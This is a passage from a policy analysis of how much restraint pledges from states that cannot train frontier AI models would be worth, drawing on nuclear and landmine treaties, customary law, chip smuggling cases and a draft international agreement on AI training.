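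The neighbours' promises probably had little to do with the change of policy. They had been in place since around 1970, and neither Argentina nor Brazil changed its policy for at least ten years after that. Carasales lists seven causes, including civilian government, economic difficulties, presidential leadership and forceful international pressure, but not the regional treaty, Tlatelolco. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) calls the bilateral approach the key and says that the fall of the military regimes contributed. It describes Tlatelolco as a further barrier to nuclear weapons that also reduced the fears behind them.

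Neither main rival explanation is complete. The return of civilian government clearly sped up the thaw but can't have started it, because the thaw began under military rule. Inspections can't have started it either, because no document the two countries signed before 1989 used the word. They accepted inspections because, by 1990, they could see that other governments would not take their mutual trust as proof.

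Foreign pressure may explain why Argentina and Brazil accepted binding rules. Da Silva and Mallmann (2019) note that the Treaty of Tlatelolco did not stop the United States from pressing both countries to join the NPT, which Argentina did in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Carasales gives outside pressure a smaller role in the early years. But he was an Argentine ambassador, and Goldemberg served in the Brazilian government that signed the 1991 agreements, so both had some reason to credit their own countries.

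The weaker states did help in another way, by having a treaty ready. Argentina and Brazil considered the NPT discriminatory, but Tlatelolco applies the same ban to every member, so they could join it without accepting a lower status. MIRI's proposed agreement also treats its members equally, which might make it easier for a government that had changed its mind for other reasons to accept.

All five nuclear-weapon states also ratified a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco in which they promise not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members or threaten to do so. This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of weak states winning a concession from capable ones by renouncing something. The five conceded little, since none of them had much reason to attack Latin America with nuclear weapons and they did not have to give up any warheads.

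### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in 2017, is a harder test, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The United States, Britain and France announced at once that they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it" (quoted in Goldemberg et al.).

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications and came into force in January 2021. By late 2022 it had 68 parties, more than a third of UN members, which would have been enough to start a cascade of other states joining if only numbers mattered. Four years later it had just 75, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's view that a cascade also requires certain critical states to join.

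The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine countries that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The 75 parties attended, along with 26 countries that had signed but not ratified and 46 observers. The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, took the attendance of almost 150 countries as a sign of growing interest in the threat from nuclear weapons.

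Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week. Parke said both governments knew the conference would focus on this issue.

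The timing suggests that the conference had some influence, but test veterans and victims had campaigned in both countries for decades, so it may at most have affected the date. Neither measure removes a weapon. According to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026), the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that he expected the total to grow. Supporters could reply that arsenals would have grown faster without the treaty, but nobody can check this.

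The nuclear states also find it easier to refuse because they all do. Each can point to the other eight, and most of their allies have stayed out too. The United States and China could do the same over frontier training, each citing the other as the reason it can't stop.

### The landmine ban and the states that left it

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the best evidence for the norm argument. By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of all states, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. France and Britain joined them in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December. The United States, Russia and China opposed it. Petrova, a political scientist who studied this ban and the later one on cluster munitions, argues that great-power opposition can help norms spread if campaigners and leading states work actively for change.

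The ban also seems to have influenced the United States, a capable state that refused to join, though American governments ignored the norm when they had a strong enough reason. In 2014 the United States announced it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, which brought its policy close to the treaty's terms. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

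Landmines are a favourable case for pledges from weak states, because almost any army can afford them. A poor country that signed the treaty gave up a weapon it might well have used, and many had stored mines to destroy. A ban on frontier training would resemble the treaty in this respect only if its threshold were as low as MIRI's. Landmine campaigners could also show photographs of people who had lost their legs. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. Such harm is harder to show for a training ban, because the models it would prevent have not been trained.

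In December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first countries to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Ukraine, which can't withdraw while it is at war, declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but several members dispute its right to do so.

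The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, while the Baltic states were preparing to leave. Neither island state is likely to face a land invasion, so their promises did nothing to reassure Estonia. The states that left had a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty, and a ban on training frontier AI models could lose members in the same way. If China stayed out, Japan and South Korea would have the most reason to leave, while Tonga would have none. The number of members would barely change if those two left.

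### Military AI

Governments have also tried to agree on standards for military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The United States and China did not endorse it, The Straits Times reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

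The non-binding declaration published by REAIM (2026) starts by affirming that the responsible use of military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". It is not a restraint pledge, and states can endorse it without giving up any weapons. Even so, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

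The declaration had 40 endorsements by late February, down from more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document and more than 50 for the 2023 one, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so the declaration's content may not have been the main reason support fell.

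A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 45 countries, less than a quarter of UN members. The two leading AI powers are missing, as are India, Israel and Brazil. When most countries at a summit decline to sign, none of them has to explain why. Some capable states, including France, Britain, Germany and South Korea, endorsed the declaration, but their support was not enough to make the United States face consequences for staying out.

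The parallel talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how hard it is to keep capable states in negotiations. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how 42 states, from Germany and France to Lesotho and Sierra Leone, declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate a new agreement. Other states replied that existing law was sufficient. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single objecting state can block what the 42 propose.

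The capable states also influence what the talks cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on discussing only "lethal" autonomous weapons, while most states wanted to include weapons that injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues note that the majority could negotiate elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did. They could write a stricter text, but the states that build most of these weapons would probably not sign it.

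### How international law counts promises

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary law can bind other states too. Customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. If enough weak states renounced frontier training, they might hope to create a customary rule that also bound the United States.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar argument in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany under a rule from a 1958 convention. West Germany had never ratified the convention, but Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule bound it anyway as customary law. The Court disagreed, but it accepted that very widespread participation in a treaty could create a customary rule, even within a short time, provided that the participants included "States whose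 interests were specially affected".

The judges also did not count the absence of landlocked countries against the rule, because those countries had no interest in joining a convention on the seabed. By the same reasoning, a landlocked country that did join would presumably have counted for little in the rule's favour. A state that can't train frontier models is in much the same position under a training ban.

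Under international law, a state's restraint is evidence of a customary rule only if the state holds back because it believes it has a duty to. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied this test in the *Lotus* case of 1927, when France argued that states seldom prosecuted foreign sailors over collisions at sea and must therefore regard such prosecutions as forbidden. The Court rejected that argument. Moldova could not have trained a frontier model, so the fact that it hasn't is no evidence of a customary rule. Its promise not to train one might be slightly better evidence, because it could show what the government thinks the law should be.

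In 1996 the Court applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. Large majorities in the General Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal, but the judges found no specific customary ban, because several states still relied on nuclear deterrence. A state can also escape a customary rule by objecting persistently while it is forming. The United States, Britain and France took this precaution in 2017 by denying that the nuclear ban treaty contributed to customary law.

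Weak states can reply that a state can be specially affected by an activity it doesn't carry out. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission described specially affected states as those particularly involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. The Marshall Islands, for example, never built a nuclear weapon, but the United States tested 67 of them there. If frontier training endangers everyone, as MIRI's researchers believe, Moldova can claim to be as affected as any other state. But "specially" loses its meaning if it covers every state, and a court would still ask whether the countries doing the training had accepted the rule.

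The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, gives capable states a formal veto. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators drew up the list. Ratification by a state not on the list, such as Lesotho, can't substitute for ratification by one that is. By 2024 the treaty had 178 ratifications but was still not in force, because nine of the 44 were missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

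The test-ban treaty has still had some effect. Its monitoring network, which Goldemberg and colleagues praise as non-intrusive, has already detected North Korea's tests. Between 1998 and 2025, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon. Most of the restraint came from capable states' own moratoriums, several of which predate the treaty.

The drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose between these designs. The nuclear ban's rule lets incapable states bring a treaty into force without any state that it would restrain, while the test ban's rule lets one capable state block the treaty for all the others. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a rule between the two, requiring 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. It took force in 2005 without the United States.

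An AI treaty could base its requirement on shares of computing power instead of emissions. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total in early 2025, so any requirement above 25 per cent would give it a veto. China, with 15 per cent, could meet a 20 per cent requirement if countries with half of the remaining 10 per cent joined it, but the remaining countries could not meet it on their own. States with no clusters would add nothing toward any such requirement.

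### A trade coalition of middle powers

A more forceful plan would use trade restrictions to penalize countries that refuse to join. One proposed treaty would unite middle powers, meaning countries with real economic weight but no prospect of winning an AI race, without waiting for a superpower. Members would accept inspections and training limits like those in MIRI's draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them.

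The penalties would rise as an outsider carried out more dangerous research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. Members would set the red lines in advance and respond together. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. That would be a radical step, since lawyers disagree even about when a state may strike first against an expected military attack. Each new member is meant to make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated.

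The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Approximate figures for 2025, with output at market exchange rates, show how much states that could not train frontier models would add to these shares. The "least developed countries" are a UN category of more than forty poor states, including Sierra Leone and Lesotho.

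| Members | Share of world output | Share of world population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 28% | 9% | no |
| All the least developed countries | 1% | 14% | no |
| Both groups | 29% | 23% | yes |

The poorest states could therefore bring the treaty into force, but they would add very little to the economic pressure behind it. Moldova produces less than 0.02 per cent of world output, and American AI companies would lose almost no revenue if it stopped buying their services. The population requirement may still be worth having, because it would make the coalition harder to dismiss as a club of rich countries protecting their own companies.

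The strongest pressure would come from members that supply something the superpowers can't easily replace. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the advanced memory. Most states that could not train frontier models have nothing comparable to withhold, apart from any control they have over chips that pass through their territory.

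Critics object that the United States could threaten or reward coalition members one at a time instead of confronting them all together. The drafters concede the point and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might keep Canada in the coalition, but they would make joining frightening for a small country that depended on both American aid and European trade. Critics add that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous losses to get it first. The drafters agree that economic pressure might fail at that stage, so they want the coalition to form early.

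Some of the most valuable members already belong to rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, whose 26 signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. China has launched its own organisation for AI cooperation, with 37 members including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Their members could still join a third group, since Pax Silica is non-binding and Kazakhstan belongs to both. But in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman considers smaller nations already dangerously dependent on the great powers and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

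Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to build superintelligence. In a published plan, it advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use the leverage they have because the United States needs their help to beat China. A government that took this advice would have good reason to stay out of a coalition against American training.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a milder form of pressure, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members would admit AI products to their markets only if the companies accepted pre-release safety tests and independent audits. A company might well agree, because a test costs much less than losing those customers, but it could still train larger models.

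This kind of pressure depends more on how many customers a state has than on whether it can train a model. Indonesia and Nigeria together have more than 500 million people, so AI companies hoping to sell there would have some reason to listen to them. Moldova has about 2.4 million people and would have to adopt a larger market's rules to have any influence.

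## What a state without a frontier programme can refuse to host, sell or let through

A small state with few customers may still have things an AI developer wants, such as cheap electricity, land, a busy port, or a company register that requires little disclosure. If the United States and China limited frontier training at home, a developer that wanted to carry on could look for these things abroad.

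A restraint pledge from a state with no AI laboratory commits it to more if the pledge covers everything that happens on its territory. If Moldova also promises not to let anyone else train a frontier model there, developers lose a place they could have moved to. Finke thinks an AI agreement would probably end up including every state that could house frontier development, a larger group than the states that could do the work themselves.

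One state's refusal achieves little on its own. If ten countries have suitable sites and nine refuse, the developer can go to the tenth. The nine refusals still help if the tenth site is slower to connect to the grid, or if other governments can concentrate their pressure on one country. But promises about territory are most useful when nearly every possible host has made one, so there is good reason to ask many states for them.

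### Malaysia and Dubai in the Khan network

The A. Q. Khan network, which sold centrifuges to Libya, relied on firms in countries that had no weapons programme. Libyan officials told American investigators they had ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied n parts made in Europe Southeast Asia*. Each has roughly 100 different components, so the network needed about a million parts, and it divided the work among several workshops.

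One of them belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or Scope, the Malaysian subsidiary of an oil and gas group. Malaysian police found that Scope had built a factory in Shah Alam to fill a $3.4 million order from Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai trading firm (Taipei Times, 2004). Scope sent the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. The factory's manager told reporters that the customer had said the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

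The network got precision metal parts from Malaysia and used Dubai to hide where they were going. Its go-between was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who ran the Dubai company SMB Computers. President George W. Bush, quoted by Arabian Business, called the company a front for the network and Tahir the network's shipping agent. Workshops sent parts to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents that name the final customer, and the network repackaged the parts there for Libya. Tahir also sent parts from Europe by the same route, according to the Wisconsin Project (2007), an American group that tracks the arms trade.

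Smugglers had used Dubai before. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* lists several reported shipments for 1989 alone, including 100 tonnes of centrifuge-grade steel sent from Belgium to Iraq.

The ship that the authorities diverted on its way to Libya in October 2003 carried five containers of centrifuge parts. Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* reported that the boxes had Scope's name on them, which a firm that knew the real customer would probably have avoided. The police accepted that Scope had not known and cleared it of breaking any law, according to Malaysiakini's *Najib hopes report will end claims of Malaysian nuclear tie*. Their finding deserves some caution because the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in Scope's parent company. The Emirates shut down SMB and froze its accounts only after Bush had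 named it publicly.

Malaysia had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and the Emirates since 1995, and neither government broke its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors track nuclear material, which a workshop that machines metal parts doesn't have. The treaty restricts the supply of specially designed nuclear equipment, but it doesn't require governments to license private exports or check goods in transit. Libya had also accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, at least on paper. A Malaysian customs officer who opened one of Scope's boxes would probably have found no legal reason to stop it.

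### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council tried to close this gap with Resolution 1540, which it adopted in April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed on Pakistani television. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member, including those that never joined the NPT.

Under the resolution, every state must prohibit private groups from making, acquiring or transporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must account for and guard related materials. It must also control exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment (moving goods between vessels on the way), control the money and services behind the trade, and punish violations. The Council asked for "appropriate effective" controls and left each state to decide what that means.

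The resolution therefore required Lesotho, which could not build a bomb, to control what private companies moved across its border. The resolution is the closest nuclear precedent for a pledge about hosting and transit. However, the Council imposed it, so its record can't show how many states would have volunteered the same pledge.

Governments had six months to send a first report on their laws. Many missed the deadline, but more than 180 of the 193 UN members had reported by 2022. A Security Council committee compares each state's laws with a long checklist. It has found that laws against the weapons themselves are much more common than controls on transit, brokering and finance. The committee has no inspectors, so it knows more about which laws exist than whether states enforce them.

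The two countries in the Khan case took several years to pass export-control laws. The Emirates did so in 2007. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before its prime minister attended President Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington. In a case study of smuggling through Dubai and Malaysia, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, blamed both governments for failing to implement and enforce tough export controls. It added that smugglers could also exploit the strict American system, because manufacturers find it hard to tell when a buying network is deceiving them.

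Nobody can say how much smuggling Resolution 1540 has prevented, but Malaysia at least had a law to build on when American officials began to worry about AI chips. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister cited the 2010 act as an existing safeguard.

### Chips in transit and chips for rent

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have a reason to get them through other countries. In 2025 Malaysia imposed its own controls on the movement of American AI chips after pressure from Washington, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

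Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then smuggled them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. But in the same month he said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported. He may have meant that he knew of the practice but had no proof against a particular company.

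The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to reports collected in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At the price per chip in MIRI's draft, that sum would buy about 147,000 H100s. If they all ran one job at the rate assumed earlier, they could complete 5 x 10^26 operations in about 14 weeks.

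American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that they put it and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. The case shows that a trading hub can handle as many chips as a frontier programme uses, whatever investigators prove about where these ones went.

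A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without moving them, by renting computing power over the internet. Malaysian law seems to do little to address this. Asked on 12 November about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Johari said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The controls on movement apply only to chips that leave the country, so they give the government no information about how foreign customers use the chips that stay.

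This is a large omission for Malaysia, because it has no frontier developer but has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to CNA.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the renting of computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 758 H100s at 15,824 units each. A data centre with chips already installed may also need permission if it starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

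At the rate assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about 52 years to complete a run of 5 x 10^26 operations, so the rule should stop Chinese companies from training a frontier model on rented chips unless they can hide who they are. The same chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in 38 days. The rule also lets American companies train models of any size in Malaysia.

### The San Francisco Declaration

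On 15 November 2026, ten governments issued the San Francisco Declaration, a joint statement about AI supply chains from Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

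The text the governments signed, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), is weaker than VOA (2026) suggested when it described them as agreeing to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The text does not mention smuggling by name. It lists technologies whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would harm the signatories, and it reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce their respective policies. It counts ports, terminals and logistics networks as critical infrastructure. The signatories also intend to set up working groups, including one on supply-chain security hubs, but none of them promises to pass a law, search containers or share customs records.

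The declaration's signatories usefully include Singapore and the Emirates, both major trading hubs. Malaysia and Thailand did not sign, although companies in both countries were on the November blacklist. The signatories also want to keep technology away from hostile buyers, whereas a restraint pledge would limit what anyone may do with it. Qatar could therefore host the world's largest training run without contradicting the declaration, if its partners trusted the developer.

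### What MIRI's draft requires of a host

A state that accepted the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have much more specific duties. It would send the new international agency a register of the chips in every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, listing their locations, types and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The agency could also tell the state to move its chips to fewer sites if they were too scattered to monitor.

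Foreign companies could keep their data centres, but they would have to accept continuous monitoring through inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If the agency could not tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model, the operator would have to switch them off. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a permitted run above 10^22 operations in writing before it began. A government that discovered an unauthorised run would have to stop and report it.

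The draft also requires a state to tell the agency at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, even within its borders, and to wait for approval. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states agree the route and custody with the agency. Sales would normally be allowed between members but refused to countries outside the agreement.

These transfer rules apply to the sender and the receiver, but the most useful place for a smuggler may be a third country where goods only change ships. Members must give inspectors access to transport hubs and records while existing chips are being moved to declared facilities. Dubai's role in the Khan nuclear smuggling network suggests that members should also have a permanent duty to require licences for AI chips passing through their territory.

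The draft would still let a company from outside the agreement rent chips inside it. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would be watching the chips, though they say members could ban such rentals if necessary. The host's duty to admit inspectors would then stop the outside company from training a forbidden model in a member's territory.

### An offer of 500 megawatts

Suppose a country of three million people has spare hydroelectric power and no AI researchers. A foreign company offers to build a 500-megawatt cluster there. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. At the same ratios, the new cluster might have about 333,000 similar chips, and its hardware might cost nearly $12 billion. At the rate assumed earlier, it could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about two hours and one of 5 x 10^26 in about 43 days.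 The government expects to earn $60 million a year from taxes, land rent and electricity.

If the government has promised only that it will not train frontier models, it can accept the offer and the $60 million without breaking its pledge, because the company does the training. The pledge therefore does not stop a developer from training there to escape limits at home.

If the government has promised not to permit frontier training on its territory, it must either refuse the offer or accept it on the condition that the company does no frontier training there. The company could still use the cluster to run existing models for customers, as long as inspectors could check that it was doing so. A company that wants to serve customers in the region might accept this, but one that came to escape a training limit would leave. If the government thinks the company is equally likely to be either kind,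 and the fees would be the same, its expected income falls to $30 million.

| Wording of the pledge | What the company may do in the country | Expected yearly income | Yearly income given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not train" | train and run models | $60 million | none |
| "We will not permit training here" | run existing models under inspection | $30 million | $30 million |
| "We will not host large AI clusters" | nothing | none | $60 million |

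The broader promise costs this government income even though it could not have trained a model itself, and other states might offer to replace some of that income. The ban on all large clusters costs twice as much and also rules out harmless uses, but it is much easier to enforce because an inspector only has to confirm that the cluster exists.

The government would find it easier to make the promise before it receives an offer to build a cluster, when few people in the country have anything to lose from it. Once the cluster is running, local suppliers depend on it and the finance ministry has spent the taxes, so a minister who wants to restrict it has to argue with both.

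The wording would also need to cover partial training runs. Otherwise, a developer could split one large run among linked data centres in several countries, and each host could claim that the work on its soil was below the limit. The American rule on remote access addresses a similar tactic by counting linked data centres as one.

### Policing the promise

A state that promises to control its territory may be unable to do so. Johari told the Malaysian parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of the buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Sierra Leone would probably know less than Malaysia, which has a working customs service and has had a trade-control law since 2010.

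The analyst Royce Tan told The Straits Times that Malaysian data centres previously did not have to disclose their customers, and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that a company that provides only the building and its infrastructure may not know who ultimately uses the computers inside.

How hard these pledges are to enforce depends mainly on the size of what the government has to find. A 500-megawatt cluster needs a very large grid connection, and even a weak government can learn who has asked for one. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A poor state could therefore keep a promise not to host frontier-scale training, but it would struggle to find every cluster above MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Chips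 in transit are even harder to detect, because one shipping container can hold hundreds of them.

Malaysia plans a law that would require data centres to report their chip imports and power use, and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Power use would reveal a large discrepancy, such as a company that had imported thousands of chips and was using almost no electricity, but an accurate count would require someone to count the chips on site. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, power use cannot establish the exact number because chips differ and seldom draw exactly their rated power. For example, seven megawatts would supply 10,000 H100s at their rated 700 watts or 7,000 of the newer B200s at 1,000 watts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

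The inspectors need not work for the host government. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first pay for the agency's regular budget. The host would have to give inspectors legal access, keep import records and act on their findings. Outside inspectors could make a poor state's promise on hosting credible, but its promise on transit would remain weak unless exporting countries also shared their sales records.

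### Leaving it to the exporters

If exporters have to share their records anyway, they could perhaps control the chips without the hosts' help. Scher and colleagues describe a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. It would be easier for a few governments to monitor these companies than for 150 to monitor their ports.

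An American official quoted in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* said existing rules gave the US Commerce Department jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped overseas. Under the November rule, the department may also impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

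Exporters can probably do most of the tracking of new chips, but the Megaspeed case shows how slowly they may act when the chips are in another country. The American inquiry began in 2024, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for the company's sales records in May 2025, and the blacklisting came 18 months after that. A host state can supplement an exporter's sales records by sending someone to check whether the machines are still there. Malaysia could also give an order that the United States could not. After the blacklisting, it said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies, NextShark reported.

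Export controls also depend on the exporter's interests. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, but it was never enforced, and the Trump administration formally rescinded it in November 2026. Its replacement requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts certain American-linked companies. If an American developer moved abroad to escape an international training limit, the American government might be reluctant to stop it. If the host state had pledged to refuse such developers, other governments could also hold the host responsible. The pledge would also apply to Chinese-made chips, which American export rules may not reach.

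### Whether a host is still an incapable state

A country that hosts 333,000 AI chips may no longer seem unable to train frontier models. If it can train them, its pledge is not evidence about pledges from states that can't.

The chips would not immediately make the host capable. If the government seized the cluster, the foreign engineers would leave and the supplier would stop sending spare parts. MIRI's draft would also allow chips with a remote off switch. The government would still have no staff who could train a frontier model, so it would remain an incapable state as the term is used here. It would still have real power to admit or refuse the foreign company, as it did before the first chip arrived.

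A host can become more capable by bargaining for a share of the chips. Suppose the government in the example gets 5 per cent of them, about 16,700, for public use. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 42 hours and one of 5 x 10^26 in 2.4 years. The country would then need only engineers to become a later entrant, and even the narrower promise not to train models itself would begin to restrict it.

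The objection is stronger for states without enough electricity to host a large cluster. Lesotho's main hydroelectric station has a capacity of 72 megawatts, about a seventh of what the cluster in the example would need. No developer is likely to choose Lesotho for frontier training in the next few years, so a promise not to host it would be almost as empty as a promise not to do it. But a company registered there could still buy chips and install them in a third country. The most substantial clause in a pledge from a state like Lesotho would therefore be one barring companies registered there from frontier training anywhere.

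## What such a promise is worth paying for

If Lesotho barred the companies on its register from frontier training, somebody would have to check the register, and the government might ask other countries to cover the cost. Those countries should base their offer on how much the promise is worth to them, but Lesotho would sign only if the offer met the minimum it would accept. For states that can't train frontier models, those two amounts can differ greatly.

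### The price of one pledge

Let q be the chance that a state would enter frontier training within ten years if it promised nothing, either by training a model itself or by letting someone else train one there. Let r be the share of that chance that the pledge removes, and H the harm that entry would do to other countries. Let k be the compliance cost, which the state pays even if it never wanted to train anything. Then

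value of the pledge to others = q × r × H,

and a state that expects no gain from entry will sign for k.

In an invented example, q is 2 per cent, r is 0.5, H is $50 billion and k is $50 million. The pledge removes one percentage point of risk, so it is worth $500 million to others, ten times what the state needs. Any price between $50 million and $500 million would leave both sides better off.

Suppose other countries pay 150 such states $50 million each, or $7.5 billion in total. On average, three of the 150 would enter frontier AI development without pledges, and 1.5 would enter with them. Each prevented entry therefore costs $5 billion, a tenth of the $50 billion in harm it would have done.

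The result collapses when q or r is close to zero, because the payers still spend $7.5 billion:

| Chance of entry without a pledge (q) | Share the pledge removes (r) | Value of one pledge | Entries that 150 pledges prevent | Cost per prevented entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | $500 million | 1.5 | $5 billion |
| 2% | 0.05 | $50 million | 0.15 | $50 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | $25 million | 0.075 | $100 billion |
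| 0.01% | 0.5 | $2.5 million | 0.0075 | $1 trillion |

Paying k makes sense only if q × r is greater than k ÷ H, which is one in a thousand here.

The nuclear record gives a very rough idea of q and r. About 4 per cent of the NPT's non-nuclear members have launched a weapons programme in some eighty years, or half a per cent per decade. At that rate, a pledge with an r of 0.5 would be worth $125 million. But the treaty may have reduced the number of programmes, and frontier models of a given ability get cheaper much faster than bombs do, so q could be higher for AI. The sixfold difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found between members and non-members would imply an r of about 0.83 if the treaty had caused all of it. Selection probably explains much of the difference, so 0.5 is a high estimate.

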